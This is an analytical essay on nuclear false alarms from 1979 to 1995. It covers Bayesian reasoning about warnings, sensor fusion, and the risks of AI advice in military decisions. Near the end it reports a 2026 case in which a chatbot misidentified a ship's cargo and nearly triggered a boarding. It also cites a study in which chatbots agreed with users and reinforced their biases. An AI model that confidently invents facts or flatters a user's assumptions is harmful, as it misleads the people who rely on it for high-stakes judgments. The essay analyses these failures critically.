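| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon opens a threat assessment conference |
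| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally declares that there is no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

According to Hart and Goldwater, everyone had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

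The best of these reasons was that the sensors showed no missiles. The officers could see this because the satellites and coastal radars sent their data straight to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. For submarine-launched missiles, each duty officer could therefore compare the sensor data with NORAD's version. Brown noted in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that both appeared on the same display boards, so the officers knew from the beginning that the warning was probably false. By contrast, a Patriot crew in 2003 had to open another tab to see whether the supposed missile was flying at the speed of an aircraft.

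The northern radars, which would detect intercontinental missiles, reported only to NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 of those missiles, SAC could not check the radars directly and had to rely on the satellites and on what NORAD reported. NORAD's screens stayed correct because they received the data by another route, but its staff could not see the false messages their equipment was sending.

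The alarm lasted 32 minutes, about as long as a missile takes to fly from the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain if everyone knew the warning was false. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because NORAD had called the data false nine minutes before the conference began. He thinks the officers followed their checklists, which had no entry for a machine behaving strangely. The conference also sent the Pacific Command's aircraft into the air, where it stayed for several hours.

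A famous story about Brzezinski may be about this night. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball and Podvig place it on June 3. The June date fits the figures better, since the 200 and 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen add up to 2,220, but it fits the timeline less well. The White House normally joined at the threat assessment conference, and by then the duty officers had rejected the data. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was told about the warning but not about the officers' doubts.

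### What changed afterward

NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, then ran the system in its June 3 configuration to reproduce the fault. On June 6 the fault returned, the new program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD declared within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays. The alarm went no further than a missile display conference, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's first response as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. That defense is weaker for June 6, when everyone knew the system was sending false messages.

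The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the permanent changes in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The largest was a separate $16 million test center in Colorado Springs, built so that nobody would have to test software on the live system. NORAD also began checking its lines with ordinary test messages instead of blank attack warnings. A new screen showed its staff what they were sending to the other command posts, and NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

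SAC also changed its procedures. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first under most conditions. The command posts also kept a telephone line open between them. Officers could use it to override a false computer warning immediately, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

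Most of these changes made it easier for people to compare two sources or notice a false message. The auditors expected the changes to prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 failures, but warned that no system could allow for every exception. Brown also told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead anyone to ignore a real one.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm indicated one launch from the United States, and within minutes the count rose to five. The alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military. Petrov judged the alert false and told his superiors so less than five minutes after it began.

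The satellite had probably detected sunlight. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) shows that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment. The satellite viewed the base from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but high clouds could have reflected the light above most of the atmosphere. The reflection would have looked to the sensor like the hot gas from a missile.

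Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post that he "had a funny feeling in my gut", and popular accounts such as NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* emphasize this. But he also reasoned that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system had flaws. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov spent most of his time improving the system's software, and the Soviet military had put the system into service before it was fully ready.

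Petrov's strongest reason to doubt the alarm was that the warning system was new and had known defects, which made a false alarm quite likely. Few people knew those defects better than he did.

The number of missiles was useful evidence too, but less reliable. Even a large attack begins with a first launch, so a low count meant little when the alarm started and became stronger evidence of a false alarm as minutes passed without hundreds more. Relying on the count also assumed that Petrov knew how the Americans planned to fight. In June 1980, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, had urged the White House to develop "less cataclysmic options" than its existing war plan. The same reasoning would have favored believing the 1979 warning, which showed a simulated attack of 1,400 missiles.

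Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was hardly evidence of a false alarm when Petrov decided, though it was good evidence later, because Soviet radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. Five minutes after a real launch, they would also have shown nothing unusual.

Petrov's decision was therefore a reasonable judgment on incomplete evidence, and he was lucky in the kind of error he faced. It also mattered that he knew the software so well, because another officer might have known only that the computer was reporting an attack.

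It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision to launch, and Soviet planning relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If he had wrongly confirmed the attack, others would probably have examined the warning, and radar data was still to come. But he could not be sure of that, and his confirmation would have put pressure on his superiors.

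The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. This addressed the cause of the alarm, because sunlight that reflects toward one satellite will miss another watching from a different angle. It did not satisfy the two-sensor rule, because both satellites used infrared sensors.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked like a missile from an American submarine on Russian early-warning radar. Petrov's reasoning about small numbers of missiles would have been less reassuring here, because an attack might have started with a single missile exploded at high altitude to blind Russia's radars before the rest arrived.

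Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used, for the first time, the nuclear briefcase that connects the president with the military command. Within several minutes, radar data showed that the rocket was heading out to sea and away from Russia. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields may also have helped by showing no launches there.

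Historians disagree about how alarmed the Russian leadership was, partly because the best-known evidence is Yeltsin's own public statement. The technical mistake is clearer. As with the falling debris off Oregon, the radar had detected a real object, and people had to work out what it was. A second sensor would only have confirmed that a rocket was there. To identify it, the officers needed either the Norwegian notice or a few more minutes of tracking, and they had time for the tracking.

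### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in 1980 the "total system worked properly" because people caught the electronic errors. Brown had written much the same to Carter after the 1979 alarm. This fits the research on high-reliability organizations, which attributes much of their safety to redundancy, meaning backups and overlapping checks.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accidents theory, was more pessimistic. He argued that redundancy can make a very complex system more dangerous, because every added part can fail or interact with the others. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* and found more support for Perrow's.

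The American alarms support Perrow's account of how false alarms start. A test of the warning computers caused the false attack warning in 1979. A message meant to show that the lines were working caused the alarm of June 3, 1980, and an attempt to diagnose that alarm caused another on June 6. Even the conference that the Pentagon called to end the June 3 alarm caused another aircraft to take off.

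The evidence on how the alarms ended favors the high-reliability view. Officers rejected the false 1979 attack within minutes, even though it came from a realistic simulation and lacked the obvious errors that exposed the bad chip. The direct sensor data had been part of the design for years, and the officers used them as intended. Redundancy helped when the second source was separate from the part that failed, but it caused trouble when NORAD ran tests and line checks through the same equipment that carried real warnings.

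Luck still mattered. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that an alarm could have turned out worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the Soviet Union launched missiles in an exercise in March 1980, and that the possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have shown real launches. The officers could still have noticed that the sensors showed four missiles rather than 200, but they would have lost their simplest reason for dismissing the warning.

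The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says low tension was another piece of luck, because it made people skeptical of the 1979 warning from the start. But low tension cannot explain all four cases. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, and in September 1983 Soviet leaders were seriously worried about an American attack. The National Security Archive also mentions false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People rejected alarms in tense times as well as calm ones, although nobody can say how many more alarms they would have rejected.

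The two theories also differ on whether the military learns from its failures. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none the following June, which suggests it had learned something. But seven months after a test on the live system had caused a false alarm, NORAD was still looking for faults on that system. Sagan thought defense officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape to questioning how they had organized the work. The chip may not be the whole explanation. NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests, and Podvig points out that stray twos do not account for a display of 9,000 missiles.

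Frequent false alarms could have made the officers better or worse at their job. Seven conferences a day gave them far more practice with doubtful data than a Patriot crew got. But in a State Department (1979) memo, Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts. Podvig does not think the presence of people guarantees much. In June 1980 the officers had sensor data showing no attack but still gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers. He suspects that a polished AI assessment would be harder to dismiss.

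Brown, who had praised the system in 1979, told Carter in June 1980 that the situation was "very serious", but he remained confident that the human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. Odom wanted the president to depend less on those safeguards. He proposed forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond when he chose, not "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

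## How far should a warning of a rare attack be believed?

Statistics supported the officers who rejected the Cold War false alarms, because even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is very rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes this problem in cars. Even if a sensor catches nearly every impending crash and seldom goes off by mistake, most of its alarms will be false because cars are so rarely about to crash.

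Three quantities determine how likely a warning is to be true. The base rate, *p*, is the chance of an attack in a given period before any warning arrives. The detection rate, *h*, is the chance of a warning if there is an attack, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance of a warning if there is none. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines them:

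P(attack | warning) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the period is an eight-hour watch, *p* is 1 in 100,000, *h* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001. That gives about one false alarm a year and about a 1 percent yearly chance of attack. Over ten million watches there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the warnings would be true.

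A warning is important evidence, because it raises the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. It multiplies the odds of attack by the ratio *h*/*f*, here 990. But an officer who knows that the system detects 99 percent of attacks could easily conclude, wrongly, that a warning is 99 percent certain.

| Illustrative case | Base rate per watch | Chance that the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
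| One sensor, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | About 91% |
| Two sensors, one repeating half of the other's false alarms | 1 in 100,000 | About 2% |
| One sensor, grave crisis | 1 in 100 | About 91% |

### What a second sensor adds

If two sensors of this quality err independently, both will give a false alarm in only one watch in a million, and both will detect a real attack 98 percent of the time. A warning from both is therefore about 91 percent likely to be true, which is the argument for the two-sensor rule.

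Nearly all of that gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both sensors give a false alarm together once in 2,000 watches, and the chance that a joint warning is true falls to about 2 percent. Even if it repeats only one in a hundred, the chance is about 50 percent. A satellite and a radar share few errors, but two Patriot radars of the same type, or two displays fed by the same computer, could share many.

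The second sensor is just as useful when it detects nothing. In the example, the chance of attack would then fall from 1 percent to about 1 in 10,000, provided the sensor could have detected a real missile by that time. Waiting a few minutes for radar data can therefore remove most of the doubt about a satellite warning.

Software that merges the sensors' data can make this check harder. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes how Chinese military researchers have used machine learning to combine readings from several sensors into a single assessment. This assessment may well be more accurate than any one sensor, and the software can still produce it if one sensor fails. But the person reading it may no longer know whether satellite and radar both detected a missile, or whether only one did and its signal was strong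 enough to decide the result. Richter and Tom suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would preserve the check. They cannot tell with high confidence whether China requires two sensors to agree.

Asking another AI model for a second opinion is a poor substitute for another sensor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither study used missile data or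 measured what share of false alarms a second warning model would repeat. But both suggest that agreement between models is much weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

### What a crisis changes

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so officers should take a warning more seriously then. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100 per watch, a warning from a single sensor is about 91 percent likely to be true. Believing that the danger has risen a thousandfold raises officers' confidence in a warning as much as a second independent sensor would.

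Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD once in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Intelligence that war was near could therefore combine with one sensor's false alarm to produce a confident report of an attack. Blair also wrote that NORAD feared sabotage enough to count an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

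Officers in a crisis may misjudge how likely an attack is. Engineers can estimate a satellite's false-alarm rate from years of operation, but nobody has a comparable record of how often governments wrongly expect a nuclear attack. Suppose the real base rate is still 1 in 100,000 and the officers believe it is 1 in 100. They will think a single warning is 91 percent likely to be true when the correct figure is 1 percent, even though the sensor works as well as before.

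That appendix is part of *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, which estimates how much of the yearly risk comes from crises. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar evidence before launching, a policy they call launch under attack. In a crisis they assume launch on warning, for which evidence from one kind of sensor is enough. On their assumptions, crises take up well under 1 percent of the time but account for about half of the average risk. Marsh's earlier thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning.

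Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the total risk, an average of about 2 percent a year, deserves less confidence. Their 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 7 percent. They found only one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which a false warning had reached a national leader in a calm period. From that one case, their formula puts the chance that a leader would launch the next time at one in three on average. For a crisis they had no cases and used an average of one in two. These numbers mostly reflect a lack of evidence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* likewise calls the probabilities for warning systems in general "fuzzy" because so few events are available. In the one-sensor example, the chance that the warning is true would rise to about 9 percent if the base rate were ten times higher and fall to 0.1 percent if it were ten times lower.

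### Adding the person

A false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it. If false alarms occur at rate *f* and the person accepts each one with probability *q*, the person acts on false alarms at a rate of *f* × *q*.

Suppose an improved machine cuts *f* from 0.001 to 0.0002. Its operators see fewer mistakes and check less, as people in experiments have tended to do, and *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The rate of mistaken actions then rises from 1 to 1.4 in 10,000, even though the machine gives one-fifth as many false alarms. That rate would have fallen if *q* had stayed below 0.5. How far trust would rise in a warning center is unknown, and testing the machine alone would not measure it.

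Barrett and colleagues' model has a similar offset for a different reason. Fewer false alarms mean a shorter record of officers rejecting them, and so less evidence that officers will reject the next one. Cutting false alarms therefore reduces the modeled risk of war less than proportionally. This effect comes from how the model estimates probabilities, not from evidence about psychology.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, directly measured how much people contributed. Eighteen graduate students looked for weapons in images of baggage with help from a machine that was correct 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. When the machine gave simple "danger" or "safe" messages, the students and the machine together were better at distinguishing dangerous bags from safe ones than the machine alone, by about 70 percent with the worst machine and 11 percent with the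 best. When the best machine also marked its less certain judgments, the students did worse than the machine alone. Only six students worked at each level of reliability, so the exact percentages mean little.

Operators who doubt false alarms will also doubt some true warnings. Suppose the cautious operators who accept 10 percent of false alarms accept 60 percent of true warnings. If the system detects 99 percent of attacks, these operators would fail to respond to about 41 percent of them. If the more trusting operators accept 95 percent of true warnings, they would miss about 6 percent. Compared with the cautious operators and the older machine, the trusting operators would act on roughly a dozen more false alarms for every additional real attack they answered.

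An operator is valuable if they accept true warnings more often than false ones. An operator who rejects half of all warnings at random halves the number of mistaken actions but leaves each accepted warning as doubtful as before. One who accepts 60 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones multiplies the odds that an accepted warning is true by six, which makes them a useful but rather weak second sensor. Operators can do better if they have separate evidence. Sorkin and Woods, cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found that people with an automated aid may outperform people alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

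### How sure is sure enough?

Whether to act on a warning depends on the harm from each kind of error as well as on the probability. Let *A* be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the additional harm from failing to act on a real attack. Acting causes less expected harm when

P(attack | warning) > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50 percent. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and may save the aircraft. If missing an attack would be a thousand times worse than a needless start, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, so a warning that is 1 percent likely to be true is enough. If launching missiles by mistake would be a hundred times worse than failing to launch them during a real attack, the threshold is about 99 percent, and even the 91 percent warning is not enough. A warning can therefore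 justify protecting the bombers while being far too weak to justify a launch.

Military warning systems already use different thresholds for different purposes. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual that Strategic Command released in redacted form. According to the manual, the rate of false reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero. Commanders facing short-range missiles have chosen "assured" warning, which is faster but produces more false reports, while warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. Both kinds rely on some of the same satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect warnings to both a Patriot battery and the president's advisers.

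Advocates of deterrence tend to assign *M* a high value. The National Security Archive (2019) explains that American planners wanted to hit enemy missile bases and command centers quickly. Waiting could lose both the targets and the American missiles meant for them. A reputation for waiting might also tempt an enemy to strike first. If so, the policy affects the base rate, which the simple threshold treats as fixed. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues for taking surprise attack seriously, but it also notes that tracking an incoming rocket does not prove that it carries a nuclear weapon. Even a perfect missile detector could not confirm that before impact.

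Advocates of restraint put more weight on *A*. A mistaken launch could start the war that the warning system exists to prevent, and the missiles cannot be recalled. They also think *M* is smaller than it looks, since retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight and submarines could still retaliate later. A War on the Rocks critique of the deterrence case describes a surprise attack as unlikely and raises the question of how that risk compares with the risk of a wrongful launch. Another article there describes launch under attack as an inadequate remnant of the Cold War, because a president might have to decide before anyone has confirmed that the warning is real.

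In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe worked through the comparison at the US National Defense University. They found that no achievable false-alarm rate would justify launch on warning if the retaliation has no upper limit. Launching could be rational if the sensors showed that the attack was limited, for example to ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people. Their base rate comes from wars since 1816, a doubtful guide to nuclear war, so the general conclusion is more useful than the exact thresholds. The conclusion is also notable because Nuño and Standley are among those accused in the War on the Rocks critique of neglecting the risk of a mistaken launch.

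Analysts can also miss real attacks. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies the same reasoning to Pearl Harbor, where American analysts misread the evidence from the Japanese fleet's radio silence. In the paper's model, an analyst repeatedly chooses between warning now and waiting for another signal, and the right choice depends on how long the response takes. An attack that is still improbable may therefore justify an alert, particularly when the response is slow and easy to reverse.

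### The odds facing Patriot in 2003

The 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements in Iraq give about 4,556 flights per missile, which the Defense Science Board rounded to "4,000-to-1". Including the six Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews let pass lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1. Both ratios are rough, because the board thought friendly aircraft could have been observed millions of times.

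Suppose Patriot's computer had detected 99 percent of the nine missiles and mistaken one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. It would have given about nine true warnings and 41 false ones, so about 18 percent of its warnings would have been true. If Iraq had fired a thousand missiles during the same number of friendly flights, about 96 percent would have been true. The board and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* both note that automation would have made more sense in such a war. The crews had learned to trust warnings to a degree that suited a different ratio of missiles to friendly flights.

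Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. That is the joint rate, *f* × *q*, which can't be separated into its two factors because nobody has published how many false tracks the crews rejected. To be 95 percent confident that a new system would do better, testers would need more than 60,000 realistic flights without a mistaken shot.

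## How could AI advice distort a nuclear decision?

Engineers can measure a new air defense system's errors by flying thousands of aircraft past it, but nobody can test a nuclear warning center against a real attack. The best evidence about AI advice in nuclear command therefore comes mainly from conventional military intelligence, where the United States already relies on AI, and from simulated crises. As far as outsiders can tell, nuclear command used little modern AI in late 2026, at least where people judge a warning or choose a response.

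### What the nuclear powers have and what they plan

By the 1970s, according to Hays, American satellites already recognized infrared signatures automatically to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Machine learning differs from that earlier software because it derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote, which can make its mistakes harder to predict.

In March 2025, Strategic Command told the Senate that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also wrote that it needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms, and that it saw opportunities to move toward adopting AI in the nuclear architecture. This suggests that it was still preparing. Ten months later, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

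In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) likewise think nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They describe some progress, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but most of the department's AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

The most relevant new project comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the unit announced plans for technology that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

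| Use | Publicly known status | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recognizes missile plumes in satellite data | In service by the 1970s | Hays |
| Machine learning to reject false missile tracks | In development for the US Space Force in 2024 | Agahi |
| AI to separate threats from space debris or sunlight | Under exploration | Hays |
| AI to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plan announced in September 2026 | Agahi |
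| AI to protect nuclear command from cyberattack | Work under way | Scharre and Depp |
| AI at critical decision points | No explicit policy decision as of January 2026 | Hays |
| AI in conventional planning and intelligence analysis | In use, including in the 2026 war with Iran | Scharre and Depp |

Outsiders know less about Russia and China. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting. These requests don't show what the military received, and they cover the armed forces in general. Chinese research on merging warning data is also evidence of interest rather than of a working system. There is hardly even that much evidence about Russia. Perimeter, its system for passing on launch orders, dates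 from long before modern machine learning, so its existence is little evidence of what Russia has done with AI since.

Conventional military uses of AI may matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, so it could influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in systems outside nuclear command could also give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

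This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's view, because the Pentagon can give nuclear AI a low priority while AI in ordinary intelligence work still shapes what a president believes during a nuclear crisis. For example, a mistaken report that an enemy is preparing to attack would make officers more likely to believe the next alarm.

### A label that nobody questions

In 2024, Northrop Grumman, an American defense contractor, was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Patriot's computer did something similar when it classified the British Tornado. If the software labels something harmless as a missile, the warning team may accept the label, and if it labels a real missile as clutter, the team may never consider the track.

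Years of operation without an attack would reveal false alarms but not the filter's potential to miss a real attack. Operators can investigate each false missile, but a filter that would discard a real attack appears to work perfectly until one happens. A contractor could therefore show a large and genuine fall in false tracks without showing that the filter was safe.

AI could also misjudge a suspected launch when comparing its infrared signature with those of earlier launches. It might fail to recognize a new type of missile or mistake a harmless rocket for a missile. In 1995, a Norwegian rocket resembled a missile on Russian radar. An adversary who knew how the software worked could also try to imitate a missile or disguise one. Hays lists this kind of deception among the main risks of adding AI.

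A correct label can also mislead. Agahi separates detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. In March 1980, for example, sensors correctly detected Soviet missile launches, but the launches were part of an exercise.

Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". If that happened in a warning center, making contrary evidence easier to see would not be enough to stop operators from following wrong advice.

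The Wharton finding is about people using chatbots, though, and nobody has shown the same behavior in an officer deciding whether a missile is real. Officers might well be wary of a rare alarm, as the Israeli experiments suggest, but less careful with the thousands of routine tracks the software filters every year.

### One score from two sensors

Software that merges warning data can hide a conflict between the sensors. For example, it might multiply the odds of an attack by one factor for the satellite data and another for the radar data, assuming that the two sensors err independently.

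| | Satellite data multiply the odds by | Radar data multiply the odds by | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second night | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |

An officer shown only the final score would see the same number on both nights. But the two sensors agree on the first night and conflict on the second, and that conflict suggests that one of them may be faulty.

If the software has the right error rates, the two scores deserve equal confidence. Showing the sensors separately is useful because those rates may be wrong. Satellite data that normally raise the odds a thousandfold deserve much less weight when sunlight reaches the satellite at an angle its designers did not allow for. An officer who knows that the radar shows nothing has a reason to suspect such a problem, but cannot learn this from the merged score alone.

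In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the command posts' displays showed different numbers of missiles. Software that reconciled the displays into a single picture would have removed that clue. Such software could also hide a failed input, as the *Gettysburg*'s display did.

This argument is based on how such software works rather than on an accident involving a nuclear warning built from combined sensor data. The severity of the danger depends on the display. If the Defense Innovation Unit's system let an officer immediately see what each sensor had contributed, it could combine the data without hiding the conflict.

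### How doubt disappears on the way up

A warning passes through several people before it reaches the president, and each of them has to shorten it. Suppose an AI system finds it 80 percent likely that a heat signal comes from a rocket, 80 percent likely that the rocket is a missile and not a space launch, and 80 percent likely that the missile is heading for the United States. If each figure assumes that the previous step was right, the chance that all three are right is

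0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51 percent. Someone who keeps only the likeliest answer at each step will report that a missile is heading for the United States. Every step of that summary is reasonable, but the conclusion is little better than a coin toss.

Bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources or failed to ask where the data came from, according to Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming scholar and former Air Force intelligence officer quoted in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the origin of the data.

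In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed on September 18 that the report was wrong and that an analyst had used AI to produce it. Its story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four anonymous sources.

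The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a summary of CNN's story, the analyst questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and its answer about the cargo was wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports.

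According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate, and US forces began preparing to intercept the vessel. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more deeply into the report "only just before the planned operation", according to the passage of CNN's story reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

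One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The boarding never happened, so nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting, but an armed American search of a Chinese ship would very likely have caused a serious diplomatic crisis.

The published accounts do not identify the chatbot or give the analyst's question. They also leave open whether the chatbot expressed any doubt and whether the analyst tried to check its answer. Keating notes that CNN's story did not explain how the error came to light, so a required review, one suspicious officer or luck could have stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN's story did not give the ship's destination. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

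The lesson of this case depends on the missing details. If the chatbot gave a hedged answer and the analyst removed the hedge, better rules for writing reports might prevent a repeat. If the chatbot confidently invented the cargo, the analyst needed a way to trace the claim to a source. The wording of the question may also have mattered. Defense One cites a February 2026 Princeton study in which chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence and reinforced their biases. If the analyst already suspected a nuclear cargo and worded the question that way, the chatbot might have just agreed.

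Keating's description of the episode as a textbook example of automation bias fits the analyst better than the commanders. Officials seem to have discovered the AI's role only when they investigated, so the commanders probably thought they were relying on a human analyst. The Israeli soldiers who trusted AI less than they trusted human intelligence officers knew which source they were judging. People can't apply that caution if the AI's work reaches them in a familiar format under a person's name.

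The officials caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report, much as American officers had in 1980. They had time to check because a cargo ship is slow. A president in a missile attack conference might have less than ten minutes, and the intelligence could have passed through several AI systems in different agencies.

The problem probably extended beyond one analyst. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets, according to The Maritime Executive. A few days later, three senators demanded investigations of reported AI failures (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Congressional auditors had found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon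 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Three people could hardly have checked how a large, decentralized military was using chatbots in a war, though even a full staff might have missed this report.

### What happened at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the same war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. People have cited the strike as a warning about AI in targeting. It may be one, but the evidence about AI is much less clear than the evidence about the ship.

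According to press accounts of the investigation, the military failed to use information it already had. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the central failures were that the military missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school and that its computer systems did not share data. Keating writes that outdated data likely caused the strike.

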